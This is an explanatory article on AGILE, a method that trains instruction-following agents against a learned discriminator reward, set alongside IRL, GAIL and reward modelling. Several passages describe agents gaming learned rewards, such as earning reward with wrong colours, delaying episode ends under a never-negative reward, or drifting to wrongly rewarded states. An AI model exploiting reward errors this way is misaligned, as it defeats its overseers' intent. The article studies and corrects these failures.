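# Learning rewards from language instructions by adversarial training, and what this shows about human values

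## Why learn a reward from instructions at all?

Adversarial reward induction trains a computer program to follow instructions when nobody has written a rule for checking the result. It uses two neural networks, a *policy* that chooses actions and a *discriminator* whose score serves as the policy's reward. The discriminator learns from an expert's examples what the world looks like after someone has carried out a given instruction. It also learns to tell those examples apart from the policy's results, so the two networks train against each other, which is why the method is called adversarial. *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, named AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), in a simulated grid of coloured blocks.

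### Rewards and returns

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some *state* $s$ (the positions of all the blocks, say), the agent takes an action $a$, and the state changes, possibly with some randomness. The policy assigns a probability to each action the agent could take in a given state. A *reward function* $r$ attaches a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

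$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

The AGILE experiments use a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, so a reward thirty steps away counts about three quarters as much as an immediate one.

The formula takes the reward $r$ as given. In a video game, the score supplies it, but most useful work has no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. A designer can write a rough approximation, but the agent often earns a high reward under it without doing what the designer wanted.

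An agent that follows instructions has one more input. Both the policy and the reward now depend on the state and on an instruction $c$, so that the same arrangement of blocks can earn a reward under one instruction and nothing under another. The simplest such reward pays out only in a *goal state*, a state in which the instruction counts as completed:

$$r(s, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in \Gamma(c) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

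where $\Gamma(c)$ is the set of all goal states for $c$. Writing this down is easy. Saying which states belong to $\Gamma(c)$ is the hard part.

### An L made of red blocks

One example from Bahdanau and colleagues is the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". A person can check the result at a glance, but a program needs a definition. On a five-by-five board, four blocks can form an L (three in a line and one at the foot) in 48 different placements, or in 96 if a mirror-image L counts. Whoever writes the definition has to decide whether it does, whether five blocks will do, whether a stray red block beside the L spoils it, and where any blue blocks may lie. In their experiments, Bahdanau and colleagues accepted reflections and rotations, and their 36 instructions for arranging blocks had about 390 million correct final states in total.

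A patient programmer could still write the check for this one instruction, but an agent that follows instructions should handle a great many, including combinations that nobody listed in advance. To return the right reward for each, a program must determine from the words alone which states count as success, so it has to be a full interpreter of the language. The designer would therefore have to build such an interpreter before teaching an agent what instructions mean.

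The looser the language, the harder it is to program a reward. Bahdanau and colleagues programmed one for a small formal language, with 990 possible instructions about spatial relations, so that they could compare their method with it. Even there they had to decide arbitrarily that "above" means immediately above, so a block in the top right corner is not "above" a block in the bottom left. It is hard to imagine a program that could judge "fold the towels" or "set the table", though people would have little trouble judging the outcome.

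Terry Winograd wrote an interpreter by hand around 1970. His program, SHRDLU, carried out typed English commands about toy blocks in a simulated world, using rules he had written for that one small world. Bahdanau and colleagues named their grid GridLU after it, and they cite Winograd's work as an example of how laborious the approach is.

### Grounding: actions or goals

Researchers call linking words to what they stand for in the world *grounding*. Many earlier robot systems grounded a command by translating it into a sequence of actions. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) objected that such a sequence often fits only the situation it came from, and they linked commands to rewards instead. A reward doesn't specify how the agent should reach the goal, so it can in principle be used in a new room or for a robot with different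 limbs.

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with the command "go to the fruit bowl". A workable reward could be little more than a detector of fruit bowls in the agent's camera view. The same detector works in every house, although the route differs, so the agent must learn the route by trial and error in each one. Fu and colleagues concede that where time or safety rules this out, a policy that maps words straight to actions may be the better choice.

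*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) describes a common design in which one module learns to ground an instruction in a goal state or a stretch of behaviour, and a separate module learns to act on the resulting reward. The survey distinguishes this from work in which the environment already gives occasional rewards and the instructions supply extra hints along the way. AGILE differs from that work because it receives no reward from the environment.

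### Inferring a reward from behaviour

If nobody can write the reward, perhaps a program can infer it by observing someone who already behaves well. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from a reward. But many rewards fit any given behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, since it makes every course of action equally good.

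The *maximum-entropy* form of IRL narrows the field with an assumption about how demonstrators behave. It supposes that a person produces a trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) with a probability that grows exponentially with its return:

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\big(R(\tau)\big).$$

A trajectory whose return is one unit higher is then about 2.7 times as likely. The learner looks for the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. A reward of zero everywhere now does badly, because it makes all trajectories equally likely even though the demonstrator keeps walking to the same chair. In practice, the learner compares where the demonstrator goes with where the best policy under the current reward would go. It raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often and lowers it where the policy goes more often. This takes a lot of computation, because the learner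 has to find a new best policy after each change to the reward.

IRL reached instructions before AGILE did, but with a good deal of hand-work left in. MacGlashan and colleagues learned from demonstrations of people's commands being carried out, and *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, a later paper on robot commands, characterises their approach as machine translation: English goes in, and out comes a logical expression that doubles as a reward function. In 2018 Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, showed online workers pictures of a simulated room before and after a robot had done something, and asked them for a command that would produce the change. From 2,037 such sentences, covering 23 tasks, a parser learned to turn English into expressions of this kind:

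$$\text{near}(\text{the}(\lambda x.\,\text{agent}(x)),\ \text{the}(\lambda y.\,\text{red}(y) \wedge \text{chair}(y)))$$

The expression is true in the goal states, which are all the states where the agent is near the red chair. Williams and colleagues give it as the reward for "go to the chair", a command that doesn't mention red. The parser performed fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.82. It also had to distinguish "go to" a room, which means getting inside it, from "go to" a chair, which only means getting close to it. Early versions often confused the two.

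The parser learned the translation, but the researchers had programmed the tests for what words such as "near", "red" and "chair" mean. The language had four spatial relations and one kind of comparison, by size. Such a system cannot handle a word like "tidy", which would have no test and no way to build one from the others. So it still needs the interpreter from the L-shape problem, though a smaller one.

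### Letting a classifier supply the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from a different complaint about IRL. If the aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, why go to the expense of recovering a reward first? Their method, GAIL, trains a discriminator $D$ that looks at a state and an action and estimates whether the pair came from the agent or from the expert. Training alternates. The discriminator gets better at separating the two sources, then the policy shifts towards behaviour that the discriminator takes for the expert's, and so on until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. Ho and Ermon note the parallel with generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator learns by producing pictures that a classifier cannot distinguish from real ones. As a formula, the two networks pull in opposite directions on one quantity:

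$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_E$ is the expert's. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, favours policies that keep some randomness in their actions. In this version $D$ is high on the agent's behaviour, so the policy is trained to lower $\log D$. AGILE reverses the sign. Its discriminator gives high scores to goal states, and the agent is rewarded for high scores.

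On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid body, it matched the expert, while plain copying of the expert's actions never got past 60%. But GAIL doesn't use language. Each discriminator covers a single behaviour, and the expert must supply complete recordings with every action in them. AGILE gives the instruction to both networks and needs only examples of finished states.

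Fu and colleagues argue that because AGILE skips IRL, its objective does not correspond to matching the expert's behaviour. Nothing guarantees, then, that a new policy trained on the finished discriminator in new surroundings would behave as the expert would. Such rewards may still work in practice, but that has to be tested by experiment.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" has another use in this literature that is easy to confuse with the first. In GAIL and AGILE, the discriminator's opponent is the policy that the researchers want to train. The training has worked if the discriminator cannot tell the policy's results from the expert's.

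*Adversarial training* in the sense that Leike and colleagues discuss is closer to a security test. Someone searches for inputs that cause a network to make mistakes, then trains the network on them. When an attacker fools a reward model, a person reviews the case and adds it to the training data. A reward model trained this way is an *attack-trained* reward model.

The two kinds of training label their examples differently. GAIL's discriminator learns to classify everything the agent does as "not the expert", and nobody checks whether the agent was right. An attack-trained model learns from cases that a person has reviewed. The two overlap somewhat, because a policy that reaches a wrong but high-scoring state gives the discriminator a useful counterexample. Still, the word "adversarial" in AGILE's name is not evidence that its reward would withstand a deliberate attack.

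### People as the source of the reward

A year before AGILE, Christiano and colleagues had shown that a reward learned from people could train agents on fairly complex tasks. Their system showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A network then learned a reward $\hat{r}$ under which the preferred clip tends to have the higher total:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}_1}{\exp \sum \hat{r}_1 + \exp \sum \hat{r}_2}$$

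The policy was trained on $\hat{r}$ at the same time. Between half an hour and five hours of a contractor's time was enough for most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games tested. With about an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

The contractors in this experiment read a description of each task, one or two sentences long, and worked out for themselves which behavior matched it. The networks received only the resulting preferences, so each new task needed a new description and a new round of comparisons. AGILE makes the instruction an input to the reward model, so that one learned reward can cover many instructions. If the model has learned what the words mean, it may also cover instructions that nobody gave examples for.

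The AGILE work had several titles. Bahdanau and colleagues presented it at a workshop in May 2018 as *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*. The longer paper of that year had "Adversarial Reward Induction" in its title, and the version for ICLR 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, was called *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. The later version also renamed the discriminator the "reward model", which shifts attention from the contest between the networks to what that contest produces.

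### Why alignment researchers took an interest

Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, co-wrote both the preferences paper and the AGILE paper. Later in 2018, he and others set out a research programme that covers both approaches. It addresses how to create agents that behave as their users intend, which they call the agent alignment problem. They propose *reward modelling*, which means learning from the user what to achieve and using reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. They list AGILE's goal-state examples as one form of user feedback, alongside preferences and demonstrations.

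Leike and colleagues favour separating "what" from "how" because people can then examine the reward model on its own, for instance by comparing its scores with the user's judgements, before they have to trust the agent. When a policy learns directly from feedback, its aims are hard to separate from its behaviour. Using a reward model also means the user has less to do. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Where that holds, people can train agents to do things they could not do or demonstrate themselves.

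It is much easier to tell a machine to make coffee every morning at eight than to make the coffee yourself for several days so that the machine can infer what you want from watching. Leike and colleagues also suggest that an instruction should be harder to spoof if it reaches the reward model through its own channel than if the agent reads it from its surroundings.

The programme's proponents also assume that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. They argue for this mostly by analogy, noting that people learn what others want and that neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, when they had enough labelled examples. They do not claim that success is assured, and they say that agents exploiting errors in the reward may be the approach's greatest weakness. They also leave aside whose preferences an agent should serve. The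 cat analogy may understate the difficulty, because people mostly agree on which animals are cats, whereas how tidy a room should be depends on who asked for the tidying.

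## How does adversarial reward induction work?

AGILE trains its discriminator on pairs of an instruction and a state. The positive examples come from a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs $(c_i, g_i)$ supplied by an expert, where $g_i$ is one goal state for the instruction $c_i$. The negative examples are pairs $(c, s)$, where $s$ is a state the agent passed through while trying to carry out the instruction $c$. A buffer $\mathcal{B}$ stores the most recent 100,000 of these pairs.

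The dataset contains only states that satisfy their instructions, so a discriminator that gave every state the highest score would fit it perfectly. The buffer provides the negative examples, and training the policy and discriminator against each other tends to make these examples useful. If the discriminator ignored colour, for example, the policy could earn its reward for "put a red circle above a blue square" by using a green circle. States with green circles would then accumulate in the buffer under that instruction, and the discriminator would have to start taking colour into account to lower its error.

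### The two objectives

The discriminator has adjustable weights $\phi$. Its output $D_\phi(c,s)$, a number between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert's dataset. Training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce a *cross-entropy loss*, a standard penalty for wrong or unsure classifications:

$$L_D(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[-\log(1-D_\phi(c,s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c_i,g_i)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log D_\phi(c_i,g_i)\big]$$

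Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs drawn from the buffer or the dataset. An expert's example that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. For the agent's states it is the other way round. (Some of the agent's states are successes, so AGILE takes its negative examples only from the lowest-scoring share $\rho$ of the buffer.)

A little calculus shows what this loss rewards. If a pair turns up with frequency $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ in the dataset and $p_{\mathcal{B}}$ among the negative examples, the score that minimises the loss is

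$$D^*(c,s) = \frac{p_{\mathcal{D}}(c,s)}{p_{\mathcal{D}}(c,s) + p_{\mathcal{B}}(c,s)},$$

which exceeds 0.5 exactly when the pair is more common among the expert's examples than among the agent's attempts. A real network cannot count pairs like this, because most exact arrangements of the board never come up twice. It has to rely on features that many examples share, such as a red circle sitting directly on top of a blue square, and those features are what could let it judge boards it has never met.

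The policy $\pi_\theta$, with its own weights $\theta$, learns to increase this return:

$$R_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat{r}_t\right] + \alpha H(\pi_\theta), \qquad \hat{r}_t = \big[D_\phi(c,s_t) > 0.5\big]$$

The square brackets in the definition of $\hat{r}_t$ equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. So the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step $t$ where the discriminator assigns a probability above 0.5 to its state $s_t$ being a goal state, and 0 otherwise. The average runs over instructions, starting positions and the policy's random choices, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as before. $H(\pi_\theta)$ is the policy's *entropy*, which is zero if the policy always picks the same action in a given state and highest if it picks all actions equally often. The entropy is weighted by $\alpha = 0.01$, which adds a small bonus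 that keeps the agent trying different actions.

In the spatial relations task, an episode lasts thirty steps and does not stop when the agent reaches a goal. An agent that reaches a goal state at step 10 and stays there earns a discounted return of about 17.4, while one that arrives at step 20 earns about 8.6. An agent therefore earns a higher return by reaching a goal state quickly and leaving it undisturbed.

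### One instruction through a round of training

The instruction "put a red circle above a blue square" becomes `NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))` in GridLU, a simulated five-by-five grid. The environment places a red circle, a blue square, one random extra object and the agent around the grid. The agent can step in four directions, pick up a block or put one down.

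Bahdanau and colleagues ran sixteen copies of the agent at once, with shared weights. Fifteen of these *workers* trained the policy. Each worker ran the policy for fifteen steps, used the discriminator to score each state against the instruction, and converted the scores into rewards of 0 or 1, which it then scaled to 0 or 0.1. The worker updated the policy with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares the rewards following an action with a prediction of them. If the rewards are higher than predicted, the policy becomes more likely to choose that action again.

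Suppose that early in training the agent drops the red circle to the *right* of the blue square, and the discriminator, which cannot yet tell left from right, scores the result at 0.6. The agent earns a reward for a mistake and becomes more likely to repeat it.

The sixteenth worker trains the discriminator. It runs episodes with the same policy, so it eventually makes the same mistake, and the misplaced circle goes into the buffer. At each update, the worker draws 128 examples from the dataset, covering many different instructions, and 128 pairs from the buffer. If the misplaced circle is among them, it adds $-\log(1-0.6)$, or about 0.92, to the total from which the worker computes the loss. The update lowers the discriminator's score for the misplaced circle. Once that score falls to 0.5 or below, the mistake no longer earns reward, and the policy can gain only by doing something else that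 scores above 0.5. Training on this task ran for 500 million steps.

The published pseudocode has an error that would affect a reimplementation. The formula for how many pairs to draw from the buffer divides by $1-\rho$ where it should divide by $\rho$. With $\rho$ at 25%, the worker has to draw 512 pairs and drop the 384 with the highest scores to keep 128. With the printed formula, it would draw only about 171 pairs and keep about 43.

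### Goal states and no actions

Examples are easier to get if the expert only has to provide finished states. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that methods that learn from complete demonstrations usually assume the demonstrator and the agent move in the same way, which may not be true. A picture of a set table looks much the same whoever set it, and the researchers suggest that people could find or label such pictures. The agent needs the pictures only during training and then works from the instruction alone, unlike agents that need a picture of the goal for every new task.

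As published, AGILE covers only commands that describe an end result, because success must be visible in a single state. "Knock before you go in" describes a sequence of events, and a picture of someone standing inside the room doesn't show whether they knocked. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* leaves such commands to later work.

The examples also include many details unrelated to the instruction. Every goal state shows the agent's position, and usually a stray block, without marking either as irrelevant. The discriminator can learn to ignore these details only because they vary between examples. If the expert always left the agent in a corner, the discriminator could learn to treat that position as part of the task.

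Since the examples contain no actions, the discriminator scores states alone. Leaving out actions may do little harm, even where they are available. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks to compare design choices. Discriminators that received only states did almost as well as those that also received actions, and on a door-opening task with human demonstrations, leaving out the expert's actions worked better. However, their demonstrations included states from the whole course of the behaviour, which give an agent a lot of information about how to proceed. AGILE's examples contain only end states, so the agent has to discover how to reach them by trial and error.

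### Separate networks for "what" and "how"

The policy and the discriminator have similar designs but share no weights. Bahdanau and colleagues expected that knowing what an instruction asks for would transfer to new circumstances better than knowing how to carry it out, much as the fruit-bowl detector works in every house. They therefore proposed keeping the trained discriminator when the environment changes and using it as the reward for further training the policy. They tested this by making some blocks immovable.

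AGILE's policy and discriminator are less independent than the design suggests. The discriminator's negative examples all come from one policy as it improves, so it is trained to reject the mistakes that policy makes. A new policy, or the old one in an altered world, may make different mistakes, and the loss doesn't ensure that the discriminator will score those low.

### How AGILE differs from GAIL

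AGILE borrows its basic set-up from GAIL, Ho and Ermon's method for imitating one expert behaviour, but it changes nearly every part:

| | GAIL | AGILE |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the discriminator | a state and an action | an instruction and a state |
| The expert's contribution | whole trajectories, including actions | finished states with their instructions |
| Meaning of a high score $D$ | the agent produced this | this is a goal state |
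| Training signal for the policy | a cost of $\log D$ | a reward of 1 if $D > 0.5$, otherwise 0 |
| The agent's data for the discriminator | fresh runs of the current policy | a buffer of past states, minus the highest-scoring ones |
| Entropy bonus | none on eight of nine tasks | weight of 0.01 |

Besides adding the instruction, AGILE changes what perfect training could achieve. Ho and Ermon proved that with an ideal discriminator and no entropy bonus, GAIL's policy minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between its own behaviour and the expert's. This measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. An AGILE agent can never reduce this divergence to zero, because the expert's examples are all end states and the agent must pass through other states to reach one. Even a flawless agent's first few steps remain easy to tell apart from the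 examples.

### A correction about the reward

Bahdanau and colleagues chose a reward of 0 or 1 because of those unavoidable early steps. In the first version of their paper, they described GAIL's reward as $\log D$ and argued that it would not suit their method. As the discriminator learned that the states along the way were not goal states, $D$ would approach zero for those states and $\log D$ would fall without limit. The agent would then receive huge penalties that varied arbitrarily from one non-goal state to the next, whereas a reward of 0 is the same for all of them.

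In an appendix to the final version, they acknowledged that they had got the comparison wrong. GAIL and AGILE differ both in the sign of the training signal and in the meaning of a high score, so translating from one to the other takes two changes. GAIL's $D$ becomes $1-D$, and the cost becomes a reward with a minus sign:

$$\log D \;\longrightarrow\; \log(1-D) \;\longrightarrow\; -\log(1-D)$$

The two formulas behave very differently at low scores:

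| Score $D(c,s)$ | AGILE's reward | $\log D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.11 | 2.30 |

With the correct translation, obvious non-goal states get almost no reward, much as they do under AGILE's own reward, so the original objection no longer applies. Bahdanau and colleagues did not try $-\log(1-D)$, though they guessed it would work.

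*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) makes the same mistake, listing $\log D$ as GAIL's reward while using a discriminator that scores the expert high. Orsini and colleagues give $-\log(1-D)$ as GAIL's original reward and note that GAIL's own notation uses the opposite convention, in which the expert scores low.

The untested reward, $-\log(1-D)$, has a known problem. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observe in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that it is never negative, so an agent can collect more reward by delaying the end of the episode. In their example, an expert walks from a first state to a second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An agent could instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the opening step before finishing. With a discount of 0.99, the direct route has a higher return only if the reward for the opening step is less than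 about 2% of the reward for the final one. With an ideal discriminator, that ratio would be about 63%, so the detour has the higher return.

That argument depends on the episode ending at the goal, after which the agent receives no more reward. AGILE's episodes always run to the last step, so an agent that reaches a goal state keeps receiving the full reward while it stays there. Under the untested reward, $-\log(1-D)$, a near miss with a score of 0.4 would still give about 0.5 per step, which might be enough to attract an agent that rarely reaches the goal. But Bahdanau and colleagues did try two similar rewards, moving the threshold away from 0.5 and using $D$ itself as the reward, which nearly equals $-\log(1-D)$ when $D$ is small. Both gave similar but slightly worse results, so their guess was probably right, and the sharp threshold seems more convenient than necessary.

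### Two ways to take in an instruction

Both networks receive the board as a colour image of 56 by 56 pixels. Bahdanau and colleagues tried two designs for combining the image with the instruction.

The first is a *neural module network*, which has one small module for each word and connects the modules according to the grammar of the instruction. There are twelve: three for colours, three for shapes, five for spatial relations and one for the agent itself. Two initial layers turn the image into a grid $h_s$ of five by five positions, one for each cell of the board, with 64 numbers at each position. For the example instruction, the network then computes

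$$h = m_{\text{north}}\Big(m_{\text{red}}\big(m_{\text{circle}}(h_s)\big),\; m_{\text{blue}}\big(m_{\text{square}}(h_s)\big)\Big)$$

One branch can pick out circles and then red ones, the other squares and then blue ones, and the "north" module combines the two. Each module performs the same kind of calculation on a left input $h_l$ and a right input $h_r$ (a word that needs only one input gets zeros for the other):

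$$m_x(h_l, h_r) = \text{ReLU}\big((1+u_x)\odot(W * [h_l; h_r]) \oplus b_x\big)$$

Here $W$ is a filter, shared by all twelve modules, that moves across the grid and combines the numbers in each three-by-three patch. Each word $x$ has its own list of 64 multipliers $u_x$ and list of 64 offsets $b_x$, which strengthen, weaken or shift the filter's outputs. The modules for "red" and "above" therefore differ only in these 128 learned numbers. $\text{ReLU}$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

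To produce a score, the discriminator takes the largest value of each of the 64 features across the board and passes these values through a small final network. This suits the task because a red circle above a blue square counts wherever it is on the board. The policy also needs the locations of the agent and any obstacles, so it has an extra layer that combines the modules' output with the original image features before it chooses an action.

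The module network is the reverse of the parser that Williams and colleagues built. It learns what the words mean from examples but is given the structure, because GridLU's instructions, unlike ordinary speech, are already bracketed formal expressions. The design also fits this task closely, since "above" means *immediately* above in GridLU, and a three-by-three patch covers exactly the neighbouring cells.

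The second design is not given the grammar. An *LSTM*, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, reads the instruction as a plain string of tokens. Its final summary, 100 numbers long, sets the multipliers and offsets for each layer of an ordinary five-layer image network. This design has to learn from the examples which colour goes with which shape. It came within a few percentage points of the module network's success rate, which suggests that the method does not depend on being given the grammar. However, the instructions were still generated by a simple formal grammar, and natural sentences vary far more.

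### Limiting the discriminator's weights

Bahdanau and colleagues found one further detail crucial. After every update, they limit the size of the discriminator's weights. Each unit in the network has a list of incoming weights $w_u$, and they multiply it by

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert w_u \rVert_2}\right),$$

where $\lVert w_u \rVert_2$ is the length of the list as a vector. A unit with weights of 3 and 4 has length 5, so its weights shrink to 0.6 and 0.8. A unit whose length is already 1 or less stays as it is.

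They give no figures for training without this limit and do not explain why it matters so much. It probably matters because it reduces overfitting. A discriminator with large weights can react sharply to tiny differences between images, which makes it easier to memorise the expert's examples and reject everything else, including correct results missing from those examples. Kostrikov and colleagues, who also trained a discriminator on a buffer of past behaviour, say that it overfits easily in that setting, and they limited theirs with a different penalty. In experiments by Orsini and colleagues, agents did very well on the easier tasks without any such limit and needed one only on the harder tasks, where ordinary ways of limiting the discriminator often worked as well as those designed for adversarial training. So AGILE probably needs some limit on its discriminator, but it may not need this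 particular one.

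## Why does training fail once the agent succeeds, and what corrects it?

Without a correction, AGILE's discriminator would treat all the agent's states as failures, even those that satisfy the instruction. Early in training that is nearly always right, because the agent hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. Once the agent starts to succeed, its correct results enter the buffer as negative examples, and the discriminator learns to score them low. These *false negatives* can take away the agent's reward soon after it learns to earn it.

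### The score of an ideal discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, derived the formula for the ideal score given earlier, and their argument works one state at a time. For a given instruction, let $p$ be the density of a state among the expert's examples and $q$ its density among the negative examples. (On a small grid, a density is just a share.) The state then contributes this much to the discriminator's loss:

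$$\ell(D) = -p\log D - q\log(1-D)$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{p}{D} + \frac{q}{1-D} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D^* = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

The second derivative, $p/D^2 + q/(1-D)^2$, is always positive, so this is a minimum. If the agent's states match the examples exactly, then $p = q$ everywhere and every score is 1/2. An image generator is meant to reach this point, where its pictures are indistinguishable from real ones. But AGILE rewards the agent only for scores above 0.5, so the agent would stop receiving any reward.

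The reward can disappear well before that. Suppose four arrangements of the blocks satisfy an instruction and the expert's examples cover them evenly, so that each has $p = 0.25$. Early on, the agent spends 1% of its time in one of the four, so $q = 0.01$. That arrangement scores 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, and the agent learns to return to it. By the time the agent spends 60% of its time there, the score has fallen to 0.25/0.85, or 0.29, and the agent gets no reward. The reward stopped when $q$ reached 0.25, even though the arrangement still satisfies the instruction.

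A discriminator that scored boards only by whether they satisfied the instruction would take longer to fail. All the expert's examples are goal states, so $p = 1$ for goal states as a whole. If the agent spends a share $Q$ of its time in goal states, they score $1/(1+Q)$, which stays above 0.5 until $Q$ reaches 100%. But the score falls from 0.99 at $Q = 1\%$ to 0.56 at $Q = 80\%$, which is close enough to 0.5 for incidental details to push it below. For example, if the agent always leaves the spare block in the same corner, the discriminator can lower its loss by scoring boards with a block in that corner below 0.5.

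### AGILE's filter

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* reports that as the policy improves, the discriminator becomes less accurate, and the policy then gets worse. To correct this, a filter on the buffer discards the top-scoring fraction $1-\rho$ of the agent's states as probable successes. Bahdanau and colleagues call $\rho$ the *anticipated negative rate*.

With $\rho = 25\%$, the filter discards the top-scoring 75% of the agent's states. An agent that spends 60% of its time in its favourite goal state then loses nothing, because as long as that state ranks highest, none of it remains among the negatives. The reward runs out only when the state's share of the *remaining* negatives reaches 0.25:

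$$\frac{q - 0.75}{0.25} = 0.25 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \approx 0.81$$

Without the filter, the limit was 25% of the agent's time.

The same arithmetic suggests why $\rho = 25\%$ suited the spatial relations task. An agent that reaches the goal at step 10 of a thirty-step episode and stays there spends 70% of its time in goal states. A filter that discards the top 75% of states can remove them all. At $\rho = 50\%$, the filter would discard only the top half, so goal states making up 20% of the episode would remain, and two fifths of the negatives would be successes.

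In preliminary runs, Bahdanau and colleagues found that using the whole buffer kept the discriminator from learning a correct reward. In the main experiments, agents with larger values of $\rho$ learned faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million of the 500 million training steps, while agents with $\rho = 25\%$ stayed stable. The reward model's accuracy followed a very similar pattern.

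The recorded errors don't quite seem to fit this account. False negatives stayed below 3% of rewards, while false positives kept increasing when $\rho$ was too large. This may be because the agent leaves a correct state when it is no longer rewarded and moves to a wrong state that still is. The discriminator's mistakes would then appear as false positives.

A very small $\rho$ also causes problems, because the filter removes high-scoring near misses along with successes. By the arithmetic above, a wrong state that ranks highest stays out of the negatives until it fills more than 75% of the buffer. Near misses would be the most useful negatives for training the discriminator, so Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning $\rho$ for each task. They had a programmed check of success to tune against, but AGILE is meant for cases without one, where someone would have to judge the agent's results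 by hand.

### Measuring the damage

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much harm false negatives do. Bahdanau was one of the co-authors. They used BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only the seven-by-seven cells in front of it, and three main tasks:

- GoToLocal: go to an object of a given colour and type.
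- PickupLoc: pick up an object that the instruction may identify by its place relative to the agent's starting position, such as "a box in front of you".
- PutNextLocal: put one object next to another.

The last frame doesn't always show whether the agent has succeeded. If a ball ends up beside a key, the agent could have moved either one. Żołna and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator a memory and had it judge whole episodes, including the actions. It rewards the agent once, at the end of the episode, with $-\log(1-D)$, the formula that Bahdanau and colleagues had not tried.

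The diagnostic method, *Oracle Filtering*, uses BabyAI's programmed reward to find the agent's successful episodes and remove them from the negative examples. The agent never receives that reward, so any improvement over ordinary GAIL must come from removing these false negatives.

On GoToLocal with the smallest set of demonstrations, about 2,000 episodes, Oracle Filtering raised GAIL's success rate from 52.3% to 99.5%. Żołna and colleagues also tried a version of GoToLocal with a single instruction, "go to the red ball", and the filter raised success with the smallest set from 78.5% to 99.7%. So the problem doesn't depend on having many instructions.

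### Wrong instructions as negative examples

Oracle Filtering needs the programmed reward that the method is meant to replace, so it is useful only for diagnosis. For training, Żołna and colleagues proposed *Fake Conditioning*, which pairs an episode with a different instruction chosen at random. If the agent fetched the yellow key, the episode is a success for "pick up the yellow key" and almost certainly a failure for "pick up the red ball". The discriminator can use the second pair as a negative example even if the agent carried out its real instruction perfectly.

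In the formula, $q$ for a correctly matched pair stays close to zero however often the agent succeeds, so the pair's ideal score stays close to 1. The discriminator also still has a real difference between the positives and the negatives to learn. Under ordinary GAIL, once the agent is perfect, the discriminator can learn only quirks of the demonstrations.

Żołna and colleagues tried the swap on the agent's episodes and on the expert's. Using the agent's episodes worked better overall, partly because a discriminator that is never trained on the agent's behaviour seems easier for the agent to exploit.

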